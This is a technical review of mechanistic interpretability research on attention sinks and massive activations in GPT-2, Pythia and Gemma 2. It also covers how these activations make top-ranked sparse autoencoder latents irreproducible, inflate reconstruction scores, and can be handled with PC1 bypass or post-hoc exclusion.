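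There is older evidence from GPT-2 itself. Sun, Chen and colleagues retrained it on about 2 billion tokens with an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ in every head, which belong to no token:

$$\text{Attention} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top \; k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

Most of the attention went to the extra key, and the massive activations disappeared with no loss in performance. Adding an ordinary learned token at the start of each text did not remove them. GPT-2 therefore seems to use massive activations to build a constant key and value from a real token, which is unnecessary when both are provided directly.

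### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 has learned position vectors and query biases, and its sink depends on both. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced it in GPT-2 small. Write $x_i$ for the activation that forms the query, $x_j$ for the one that forms the key, $W_q$ and $W_k$ for a head's weights, and $b_Q$ and $b_K$ for its biases. Leaving out normalisation and scaling, the attention score is

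$$(x_i W_q + b_Q)(x_j W_k + b_K)^\top = x_i W_q W_k^\top x_j^\top + x_i W_q b_K^\top + b_Q W_k^\top x_j^\top + b_Q b_K^\top$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every key, so the softmax cancels them. This leaves the match between the two tokens and the query-bias term, which the paper calls the source-agnostic shift:

$$\Delta_j = b_Q W_k^\top x_j^\top$$

A token with a large $\Delta_j$ gets a higher score from every later token. Even a modest lead can draw most of the attention. If one of 30 tokens scores 3.6 higher than the other 29, which are tied, it gets about 56% of the attention.

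In most of GPT-2's deeper layers the first token has by far the largest shift. Counting positions from one, its origin is the first position vector, $p_1$. The MLP in block 0 transforms this vector, and the sum of the original and the transformed version is the "effective positional encoding":

$$\text{EPE}_1 = p_1 + \text{MLP}(p_1)$$

Three of its 768 coordinates (138, 378 and 447) are huge, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The vector $b_Q W_k^\top$, which the shift multiplies with the activation, is also unusually large at these coordinates. Most of the first token's lead then comes from three products:

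$$\Delta_1 \approx \sum_{d \,\in\, \{138,\,378,\,447\}} (b_Q W_k^\top)_d \; x_{1,d}$$

At every position except the first, multiplying the transformed position vector by the key weights tends to give a vector that points slightly away from the query bias.

$\text{EPE}_1$ is a simplification that passes the position vector through the first block's MLP but leaves out attention and normalisation. Its cosine similarity to the signal that $p_1$ actually adds is above 0.99 when only the MLP is considered, but the median is 0.76 when the whole first block is included, which is a good but less exact match. The interventions are stronger evidence because they change the real model while it runs.

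Ran-Milo and colleagues used 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured the attention from tokens in the second half of each input to the first token, averaged over all heads in the fourth to eleventh of GPT-2's 12 layers.

| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
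| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Swap the EPE directions of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position directions in the same place | 0.557 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Zero the key weights for the three large coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

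There is clear evidence that GPT-2's attention sink comes from the first token's position and not from the word. When the second position vector replaces the first, the first token gets only half of the 0.034 it would get if attention were perfectly even, so the sink is gone. Deleting the token's identity has no effect.

The query bias explains only part of the attention to the first token. Without it, the first token still receives seven times as much attention as it would if attention were spread evenly, and the paper acknowledges secondary contributors that it has not identified. One candidate is the bias inside LayerNorm. GPT-2's LayerNorm adds a learned vector $\beta$ to every normalised activation, so every query contains a constant term $\beta W_q$, which remains when $b_Q$ is set to zero.

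Swapping the raw position directions is a weaker control than it appears. Both swaps acted on the output of the first MLP and moved only that output's component along the chosen direction. If the output contains little of the raw position vector, the swap changes little, and the sink would survive regardless. Swapping the EPE directions is more convincing because the sink moved to the new position along with the signal.

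Delisle and Tan looked for where GPT-2 builds up the signal and found that the MLPs of blocks 0 and 2 write most strongly along PC1, as measured after block 6. Removing that component from either MLP's output barely changed the model's loss (3.926 and 3.913, compared with 3.929 normally). Replacing the PC1 component after block 6 with its average raised the loss to 4.728. Later MLPs can probably restore much of the component removed from one early MLP, which fits Ran-Milo and colleagues' observation that the later MLPs process the position vector in a similar but weaker way.

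### What Pythia and Gemma 2 lack

| Part of the GPT-2 circuit | Pythia | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vector for the first position | No | No |
| MLP in block 0 that can respond to position | No, since it runs in parallel with attention | Yes, after attention |
| Query biases | Yes | No |
| Key weights that pick out a few large coordinates | Possible | Possible |

Pythia and Gemma have no $p_1$, so the signal cannot come from the same source as in GPT-2. In Pythia, the second step also cannot happen in the same place, because an MLP could not respond to a token being first before block 1.

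Pythia could still have the last part of the circuit. It has query biases, and the key of a token with a few very large coordinates could align with them. The resulting shift in attention scores would vary with distance in the rotated quarter of each head's dimensions and work as in GPT-2 in the rest. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested only GPT-2, so it is still unknown whether Pythia uses its biases this way.

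Gemma 2 also needs a substitute for the query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that if some direction of the activations is nearly constant across tokens, the query weights can turn it into a constant query. They also point out that sinks develop in models without query biases, in models without MLPs and in models without position encodings. The GPT-2 circuit is therefore one of several ways to produce a sink.

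### Which tokens carry the variance

Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance in the middle of each model, then left out certain tokens and measured it again. These are the results, in percent, for WikiText passages of at most 128 tokens:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first array position | Also without special tokens | BOS never added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 | Same as default |
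| Pythia-160M | 92.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 | Same as default |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 | Same as default |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 98.2 |

It may seem odd that one token per passage can account for nearly all the variance. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of tokens have massive activations that move them a distance $D$ away from the other tokens, whose own variance is $V$. PC1 then points along the displacement, and its share is roughly

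$$w_1 \approx \frac{p(1-p)D^2}{V + p(1-p)D^2}$$

In GPT-2, 128 of the 9,811 tokens are first tokens, so $p$ is 1.3%. A share of 96.7% then requires $D$ to be about 47 times $\sqrt{V}$, the typical spread of the other tokens. So few tokens can produce this share because the distance is squared. The same calculation for passages of up to 512 tokens, where the share is 95.6%, also gives 47.

In the Gemma row, leaving out the first position should remove the BOS token, yet PC1's share falls only to 66.7%, and in passages of up to 512 tokens it does not change at all. The likely reason is padding, the dummy tokens that programs add to shorter texts when processing them in batches. If the padding goes on the left, the first array position of a short text holds a dummy token and the BOS token comes later. Delisle and Tan describe padding on the right for their SAE training data, but their token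 counts suggest that this measurement was padded differently.

At the 128-token limit, adding a BOS token to each of 128 passages increased the total by only 78 tokens, so 50 passages must already have been full. Only those 50 would have BOS in the first array position, so leaving that position out would remove 50 of the 128 BOS tokens. The formula then predicts a share of 66.7%, which matches the published figure. At the 512-token limit, the total rose by the full 128, so no passage was cut and the share should stay the same, as it did.

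For Gemma, the right column is therefore the one without special tokens, where the share is 14.9%. The 8.8% comes from a different experiment. Never adding BOS changes the other tokens' activations, whereas they can still attend to it if it is only left out of the statistics.

Gemma's BOS token is less extreme than GPT-2's first token. By the same formula, its displacement is about 16 times the spread of the other tokens. Gemma 2's second normalisation after each sublayer probably contributes to this difference, as it shrank the largest activation in the Llama-style model. However, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 differ in too many other ways to be sure.

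### Does Gemma 2 have massive activations?

*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, October 2024) appears to contradict these figures. It reports that Gemma 2 has no attention sinks and is almost immune to an attack that severely damages other models. The attack zeroes the few rows of an early MLP's weights that produce its largest internal values for a BOS token. Zeroing five such rows cut Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on five tasks from 73.0% to 39.4%. In Gemma 2, even zeroing all of that MLP's input weights barely reduced accuracy.

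In the paper's appendix, Oh and colleagues ran each model with and without a BOS token. They saw no unusually large values in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B without the token. When they added it, the token had extremely large values in a few coordinates, wherever in the text they put it. This agrees with the PC1 shares that Delisle and Tan measured with and without BOS. Gemma 2's training texts included the token, so Gemma-2-2B does have massive activations in normal use.

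In GPT-2, the first position produces the massive activations whatever the token, while in Gemma-2-2B they come from the token and depend little on its position. This does not hold for the whole Gemma family, since BOS in the 27B model had massive activations only at the beginning of the text.

Gemma 2 may resist the attack because its largest activations grow gradually over many layers. In Llama models, a single early layer creates the massive activations, so disabling a few of its rows removes them. Oh and colleagues attacked layer 2 of the 2B Gemma model, whereas Delisle and Tan found the strongest contributions to PC1 in the MLPs of blocks 7 and 11. Removing the PC1 component from either MLP also did not harm the model, so no single layer seems to be essential.

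The remaining disagreement is about attention sinks. Even with a BOS token, the smaller Gemma 2 models gave much more attention to recent tokens than other models did, especially to the current token. However, Oh and colleagues averaged over all heads and acknowledge that individual heads may behave differently. Gemma 2 may well have fewer or weaker sinks than GPT-2, but these averages don't show that it has none.

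### The later tokens in Pythia

Pythia differs from the other two models because its PC1 keeps most of its share of the variance when the first token is removed. Some other tokens must also carry massive activations, but Delisle and Tan do not identify them. Neither the 2024 survey of massive activations nor *House of Cards* included a Pythia model.

Their figures do allow a rough count. Assume that every token with massive activations is displaced by the same distance $D$. The drop in PC1's share when the first tokens are left out then gives both $D$ and the number of such tokens. For Pythia-160M after block 6, this works out as follows:

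| Text | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share without first tokens | Estimated massive tokens per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages of up to 128 tokens | 92.4% | 88.2% | 2.5 |
| Passages of up to 512 tokens | 91.1% | 87.1% | 2.8 |
| Chunks of 128 tokens | 87.6% | 80.0% | 2.3 |
| Chunks of 512 tokens | 66.6% | 55.0% | 2.6 |

In all four cases $D$ comes out at about 20 times the spread of the other tokens. With that value, the 33.0% share in 2,049-token contexts also implies between two and three massive tokens per context. A typical text seems to have its first token and one or two others, whether it is 128 or 2,049 tokens long.

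This rules out massive activations on every full stop or newline, since a 2,049-token context would then have dozens. It also fits what Sun, Chen and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B, where massive activations appear on the first token and on the first full stop or newline, but not on later ones. An early delimiter is therefore the best guess for Pythia, although nobody seems to have checked. The estimate is an average and assumes equal size, so it cannot distinguish one strong delimiter from several weaker ones.

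The markers that separate documents account for only about 6% of the variance along PC1. There were 22 of them in the 100,000 tokens of the long-context test, and leaving them out lowered PC1's share of the total variance from 33.0% to 31.6%. Removing 22 ordinary tokens would have lowered it far less, so some of these markers probably have massive activations.

Other models suggest that the missing BOS token matters. In Mistral-7B, Oh and colleagues found massive activations on the first full stop when the text had no BOS token. When the text began with BOS, they appeared there instead. BOS has a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where PC1's share without the first token is 2.9% when the text begins with BOS and 91.3% when it does not. The second figure is similar to Pythia's, but by the same arithmetic, about one later massive token in every five texts is enough to produce it, because Llama's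 massive activations are so large. Pythia was trained without BOS, so it never had a fixed token to carry these activations.

Another test supports the idea that position is not the only cause in Pythia. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 component with the average for its position. In GPT-2 the loss barely rose, from 3.929 to 3.933, so position is enough to predict the component. In Pythia-160M the loss rose from 3.975 to 4.054, about a third of the increase caused by using a single average for all positions, so part of the component there depends on which tokens the text contains.

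In Pythia-160M, the massive activations also appear later than in GPT-2. PC1's share is 10% after block 0, 21% after block 1, 59% after block 2 and 93% after block 3. In randomly initialised copies it stays at around 4% to 5%, so training creates the effect. Block 3's MLP seems to produce much of it, since removing the PC1 component from that MLP's output raised the loss from 3.975 to 4.746. This fits the account of Llama and Qwen, in which attention first sets a token apart and an early MLP then amplifies it. The quadratic formula does not apply directly to Pythia, because its MLPs do not multiply two projections. However, the Llama-style model still reached a maximum of 3,369 with an MLP of Pythia's type.

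The activations to leave out when training an SAE depend on the model. Dropping the first token removes nearly all of this variance in GPT-2, and dropping BOS removes most of it in Gemma-2-2B. Neither rule works in Pythia, where a filter would have to find the tokens by the size of their activations.

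## How do massive activations change which latents look important and how good a dictionary looks?

Researchers often rank an SAE's latents by how much the language model depends on them. The usual method, zero-ablation, replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, sets one latent to zero and measures how much the model's loss rises. Researchers then focus mostly on the top-ranked latents, for example when tracing which latents a model uses for a task. In GPT-2 and most Pythia models, massive activations fill the top of this ranking with latents that another training run would not reproduce. They also greatly inflate reconstruction scores.

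The evidence comes from TopK SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on ten models. They trained SAEs for each model with several random seeds, usually five, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. They then ranked the latents on about 33,000 tokens from articles outside the training sample. A latent counts as shared with another run if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any latent in the other run.

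### Which latents recur in another run

The table gives the percentage of latents shared between runs, for the whole dictionary and for the most important latents:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Whole dictionary | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 60.1 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0 | 30.0 | 47.5 | 62.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0 | 22.5 | 13.0 | 63.8 |
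| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 69.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 71.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1 | 97.5 | 92.0 | 84.4 |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents have no counterpart in another run, compared with an expected 27 or so in a random set of 50. The three larger Pythias behave like GPT-2, so learned position embeddings cannot be the cause. In the Gemma 2 models, by contrast, the most important latents are the most reproducible.

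The problem affects only the highest-ranked latents. Among the top 300, sharing is above the dictionary-wide rate in every model, and over the whole dictionary, importance and reproducibility have a weak positive rank correlation of 0.11 to 0.19. This helps to explain an apparently opposite result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and found that the latents which recur in nearly every run carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. But they removed latents at random from the stable and unstable groups, and a random sample includes few of the highest-ranked latents.

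Across the ten models, top-50 sharing falls as PC1's share of the variance rises, with a correlation of −0.93. PC1's share does not explain all of the variation, though. Llama-3.1-8B has almost the same share as GPT-2 (96.7%), yet 39.5% of its top 50 recur. The five models with the least sharing are GPT-2, the three larger Pythias and Qwen-2.5-7B. None of them adds a BOS token by default, while the two Gemmas and two Llamas do.

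Delisle and Tan suggest that Llama is affected less because its massive activations are concentrated on the BOS token. That cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-2's are just as concentrated on the first token. A likely difference is that BOS is the same in every text, so an SAE that reconstructs it badly loses no information about the text, whereas GPT-2's first token is a real word that helps predict the next one. Repeating the ranking in Gemma-2-2B without BOS would not test this cleanly, because most of its massive activations would disappear too. Llama-3.1-8B would be a better test, since PC1 keeps its share there when BOS is removed.

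### Why TopK leaves the choice open

Suppose that an activation consists only of a component of size $c$ along PC1, whose direction is $v$. The simplest SAE has one latent pointing along $v$ and gives it an activation of $c$. But two latents that point mostly elsewhere can do the same job. Define a latent's PC1 alignment as the squared cosine between its decoder direction and $v$, and take two latents with an alignment of 0.1:

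$$d_1 = 0.316\,v + 0.949\,u, \qquad d_2 = 0.316\,v - 0.949\,u$$

Here $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. If both latents have an activation of $1.58c$, the $u$ parts cancel and the sum is exactly $c\,v$.

TopK limits only the number of active latents, and both solutions are within a budget of 64. Both also have zero reconstruction error, so their loss is the same. An L1 penalty would be lower for the first solution, because its activations sum to $c$ rather than $3.16c$.

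In GPT-2, $u$ can be any direction in a 767-dimensional space, so there are infinitely many such pairs. If two training runs learn perpendicular directions $u$, the cosine between their latents is only 0.1. Neither run's latents would count as shared, even though both SAEs reconstruct the same activation perfectly.

Removing one latent of the pair is also more harmful than removing both:

| Latents removed | Squared error along PC1 | Squared error off PC1 | Total |
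|---|---|---|---|
| The single aligned latent | $c^2$ | 0 | $c^2$ |
| One of the pair | $0.25c^2$ | $2.25c^2$ | $2.5c^2$ |
| Both of the pair | $c^2$ | 0 | $c^2$ |

Zero-ablating one latent in the pair leaves the other's off-axis part uncancelled. Each latent therefore gets a higher importance score than the component they jointly represent, at least if damage to the model grows with the error.

Real dictionaries split PC1 among many more latents. On GPT-2's massive tokens, about 63 of the 64 active latents have a PC1 alignment of at least 0.01. As calculated earlier, the distance from GPT-2's first token to the other tokens is about 47 times their typical spread. If 63 latents, each with an alignment of 0.1, rebuilt equal parts of that distance, removing one would leave an off-axis error of $47 \times 3/63$, or 2.2 times the spread, which is enough to outweigh everything else the activation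 at this token represents.

### These latents in trained dictionaries

Delisle and Tan call the latents that jointly rebuild PC1 "tiles" and found between 38 and 106 per model, about 1% of the latents that still fire. Tiles have intermediate PC1 alignment, starting at 0.01 in GPT-2 and 0.03 in Pythia and Gemma. At most 2.6% of a model's tiles recur in another run, while latents with lower alignment recur at the ordinary rate. A few dictionaries also have one or two latents with an alignment above 0.6, and these recur every time.

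Gemma has tiles too. They are as irreproducible as GPT-2's, but they account for a much smaller share of the total ablation damage, so they don't reach the top of the ranking. The dictionaries of all three families therefore contain the artifact, but it distorts this measure more in some families than in others.

To find out where the damage comes from, they removed only the off-axis part of each top-50 latent's contribution, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. Across nine models, the range was 71% to 107%. Values above 100% are possible because the loss is not linear in the activation.

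This supports the cancellation account less than it seems to. A latent with an alignment of 0.1 has 90% of its squared length off the axis, so most of its effect would remain even if it cancelled nothing. Gemma's top latents, few of which can be tiles, score about 106%.

A direct measure of cancellation is more convincing. This ratio is the sum of the squared lengths of the latents' separate off-axis contributions, divided by the squared length of the summed contributions. For latents with unusually high PC1 alignment, it ranged from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B. For random sets of latents, it was between 0.89 and 0.99, as expected for unrelated contributions.

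GPT-2 also shows the pattern from the example, in which removing more latents does less harm. The increases in loss from removing the top 50 latents one at a time add up to 4.83 nats per prediction, while removing 455 PC1-aligned latents together raised the loss by 2.39 nats. Saturation could explain some of the gap, since a prediction that one removal has already ruined cannot get much worse.

The number of tiles seems to depend more on TopK's $k$ than on the dictionary's width. With $k = 64$, the median GPT-2 dictionary had 65 tiles, and halving or doubling the width changed this by at most one. With $k = 32$, it had 35. Raising $k$ from 64 to 128 added only about five tiles, so $k$ is not the only limit.

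Initialisation also affects the number of tiles. When Delisle and Tan initialised one GPT-2 latent along PC1 and then trained as usual, the median number of tiles fell to one and top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 68%. So the tiles arise from random initialisation, and TopK neither favours them nor creates pressure to remove them. But the aligned start also reduced the median number of live latents from 2,864 to 2,106 and raised the error outside PC1 by about a tenth.

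### Other ways to measure importance

Zero-ablation is only one way to rank latents. Gradient × activation multiplies each latent's activation by the sensitivity of the loss to it. Integrated gradients averages that sensitivity while all the latents grow from zero to their actual values. Resampling replaces the latent's activation, wherever it fires, with an activation it had on some other token. These are the top-50 sharing rates, in percent:

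| Model | Zero-ablation | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 12.5 | 7.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 13.0 | 17.0 | 15.0 | 50.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 45.5 | 34.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0 | 16.0 | 31.0 | 92.5 |

Gemma's good result does not hold under the two gradient methods, where its top latents are less reproducible than its dictionary as a whole. Ranking Gemma latents by gradients takes much less compute than ablating thousands of them one by one, but it could lead to the same problem as with GPT-2.

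Resampling almost removes the problem in GPT-2, probably because a tile has nearly the same activation on every first token, so swapping one value for another leaves the cancellation intact. Resampling helps less in Pythia, where the PC1 component varies more with the text. The figures for the larger Pythias and Gemma are less precise because this test covered only a preselected part of each dictionary.

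In GPT-2, most of the distortion comes from a single prediction per text. When Delisle and Tan left the first position out of the loss used for ranking, top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 70% with the same dictionaries. Removing the average top-50 latent raises the loss by 0.097 nats per prediction. If all of that increase fell on first tokens, which make up about 1.3% of this text, it would be about 7 nats each time. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of 10.8 nats, so in that case removing one such latent would nearly wipe out the model's prediction of the second token.

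Short texts therefore exaggerate the problem. The WikiText passages average about 77 tokens, and in 1,024-token contexts GPT-2's first tokens would have about a thirteenth as much weight in the ranking. Delisle and Tan did not test the ranking on long contexts.

### What the ordinary score leaves out

The FVU has a simpler problem. Split the reconstruction error into a part along PC1 and a part outside it, and let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance. The two parts are at right angles, so their squares add up:

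$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

Error along PC1 accounts for less than 0.3% of the total. Dropping that term gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

For GPT-2, the total FVU on 200,000 test tokens was 0.00443 and $w_1$ was 0.9685. Dividing the total FVU by $1 - w_1$ gives $0.00443 / 0.0315 = 0.141$, which matches the measured content FVU. On a smaller validation sample, the total FVU was 0.0043 and the content FVU was 0.137. The SAE therefore explains 99.6% of GPT-2's variance but misses about 14% of the variance outside PC1. An SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would still explain 96.9% of the total variance.

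The correction matters most when comparing models:

| Model | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 14.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 22.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

By total FVU, GPT-2's dictionary looks more than ten times as good as Gemma-2-2B's, but its content FVU is only about a third lower. Pythia-6.9B's total FVU is less than a third of Gemma-2-2B's, but its content FVU is higher. Content FVU measures the same thing in each model, unlike total FVU, but it still doesn't allow a fair comparison between models because every SAE had 64 active latents regardless of the model's width.

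This problem affects any pooled squared-error score for activations with a dominant direction and, unlike the ranking problem, does not depend on how the SAE was trained. Some released dictionaries largely avoid it through normalisation or by leaving out certain tokens.

### Which SAE designs are affected

If TopK's indifference to activation size is the cause, designs that penalise size should not have the problem. Delisle and Tan compared five designs, including Gated SAEs, in which one set of parameters determines whether a latent fires and another how strongly. Top-50 sharing, in percent, was:

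| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.0 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87.0 | 96.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10.0 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 15.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 95.0 |

Some TopK figures differ from the earlier ones because this ranking covered only the 1,500 latents with the largest average squared activation.

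ReLU with L1 stands out in every model. Sparsity does not explain this, since GPT-2's ReLU SAEs had 49 active latents per token in this comparison, but a repeat with 60 still gave 99.1%. The result agrees with *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), which found ReLU dictionaries as a whole more stable than TopK ones at the same sparsity.

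The Gated results look erratic. The standard Gated penalty acts on whether latents fire and gives no gradient to the parameters used only to set how strongly they fire. In GPT-2, adding a small L1 penalty on the strengths, applied only to those parameters, raised top-50 sharing from 11% to 89%. When the same penalty acted only through the shared encoder, sharing was 10%. This is good evidence that the erratic results come from the lack of a penalty on strength.

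Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss in GPT-2 has a similar effect. At the strongest setting in the main sweep, sharing among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and content FVU changed by less than 1%. But the setting must be chosen carefully, because the same penalty left a median of 53 live latents in a separate ten-seed experiment with clipped gradients.

The L1 penalty's effect on the dictionary does not quite fit the two-latent example, which predicts that one aligned latent should replace the tiles. Instead, the number of latents with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3 rose from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. But 72% of them now recurred in other runs, compared with 3% before. Perhaps the penalty discourages cancellation, so that a latent's off-axis part has to represent something that is actually in the activation, and different runs then learn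 the same things. The explanation of why TopK is unstable seems right, but it is incomplete as an explanation of what L1 does instead.

Greater stability comes with worse reconstruction. In GPT-2's layer 7, Gerasimov and colleagues found that a ReLU SAE with 62 active latents explained 83.3% of the variance, while a TopK SAE with 64 explained 89.2%. The ReLU SAE therefore left about one and a half times as much variance unexplained.

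The results in the JumpReLU column do not apply directly to Gemma Scope. The SAEs in that column had thresholds set by a fixed schedule, while Gemma Scope's thresholds were learned. Gemma Scope's training data also excluded the BOS token, which contains most of Gemma's massive activations.

### What this means for Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries

The most widely used GPT-2 SAEs, from *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, are ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty. The layer 6 and 7 SAEs average 50 and 57 active latents, close to the 49 and 60 in Delisle and Tan's ReLU tests on GPT-2. The near-total failure of the top 50 is therefore probably not a problem for the many findings based on these dictionaries, and the 5.5% figure can't be assumed to hold for GPT-2 SAEs in general.

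Nobody seems to have tested this on Bloom's SAEs, which would require training at least one more dictionary with a different seed. Bloom's SAEs have 24,576 latents, while the tested ones have 3,072, and Bloom trained them on 300 million tokens of web text. Delisle and Tan used 5 million tokens of Wikipedia and went through them about 16 times.

Width is unlikely to matter much for TopK tiles, given the doubling experiment, and more data would not make TopK penalise large activations. The exact sharing rates are less certain. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that stability across seeds at $k = 64$ follows an S-shaped curve as training tokens increase, reaching about 64% at a billion tokens. Sharing rates from an SAE trained on 5 million tokens could come from much earlier on such a curve.

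Bloom's training loss also divided each token's squared error by the length of its centred activation, according to code quoted by a reader of the post. If that activation is 47 times as long as usual, the error gets a forty-seventh of the usual weight. Such tokens can still dominate the loss, because squared error can grow with the square of the length, but by much less than in an ordinary squared-error loss.

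The FVU correction does not work on Bloom's published scores. The layer 7 SAE reads from the same place in GPT-2 as Delisle and Tan's, and its reported variance explained is 93.1%, an FVU of 0.069. Dividing by 0.0315 gives a content FVU of 2.2, which is worse than always outputting the average activation. This is implausible for an SAE that raises GPT-2's loss only from 3.3 to 3.45. Either the score weights first tokens less than a pooled FVU does, or this SAE misses part of PC1. Another reader noticed that the original calculation did not subtract the mean activation, but Bloom corrected this and got very similar results.

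### Two remedies

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to keep PC1 away from the SAE, which they call PC1 bypass. They subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on what is left and add the component back to the output:

$$\hat{x} = \text{SAE}\big(x - \mu - (v^\top (x - \mu))\,v\big) + \mu + (v^\top (x - \mu))\,v$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation. The language model still gets the signal it needs for its attention sinks, but no latent has to represent it.

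The other remedy, post-hoc exclusion, works on an existing dictionary. It drops every latent with a PC1 alignment of at least 0.01 from the ranking and leaves the SAE as it is. The first three columns give top-50 sharing in percent, and the last two what bypass gains over a standard SAE:

| Model | Standard | Post-hoc exclusion | Bypass | Drop in content FVU | Drop in added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
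| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 13.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 | 1.4% | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 1.9% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 0.8% | 2.8% |

"Added loss" is how much the language model's loss increases when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. These figures come from one seed per model.

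Bypass and post-hoc exclusion fix the ranking about equally well. Bypass improves reconstruction only slightly in these families, and part of the gain comes from the extra number it stores for each token. When it uses 63 latents plus the PC1 coefficient, the same total as a standard SAE, it keeps 75% of the improvement in content FVU in GPT-2, 80% in Pythia-1.4B and 68% in Gemma-2-2B. For most purposes, post-hoc exclusion seems better because it needs no retraining.

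Exclusion also discards the highly aligned latents, which recur in every run, along with the tiles. How much it removes depends on the kind of SAE. In GPT-2 it removes 2.3% of a TopK dictionary's live latents, but with the strong L1 penalty, about 1,300 of 3,072 latents were above the cutoff, and most of them were reproducible. If Bloom's dictionaries resemble the L1 dictionary, applying the rule to them would lose many good latents to solve a problem they probably don't have.

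Bypass carries the PC1 coefficient around the dictionary as a single number, so the dictionary no longer describes which tokens have massive activations. Someone studying attention sinks would have to analyse that number separately.

### Do the corrected rankings find better latents?

Reproducible latents are not necessarily easier to interpret. To test this, Delisle and Tan had one language model write a description of each latent from examples and a second model use the description to predict where the latent fires. They scored the predictions by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, then repeated the test with the two models' roles swapped.

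For GPT-2's 100 most important latents, bypass raised the score from 0.470 to 0.727 in one arrangement and from 0.665 to 0.715 in the other. The Pythia models' scores also rose in both arrangements. Gemma-2-2B's score fell slightly (from 0.800 to 0.760 and from 0.789 to 0.751), while Gemma-2-9B's barely changed.

Random GPT-2 latents already scored 0.753 and 0.714 without bypass. Bypass therefore raises the top-ranked latents to the level of an ordinary latent but does little for the dictionary as a whole. On harder tests using examples where a similar latent fires, GPT-2's gain remained in only one of the two arrangements.

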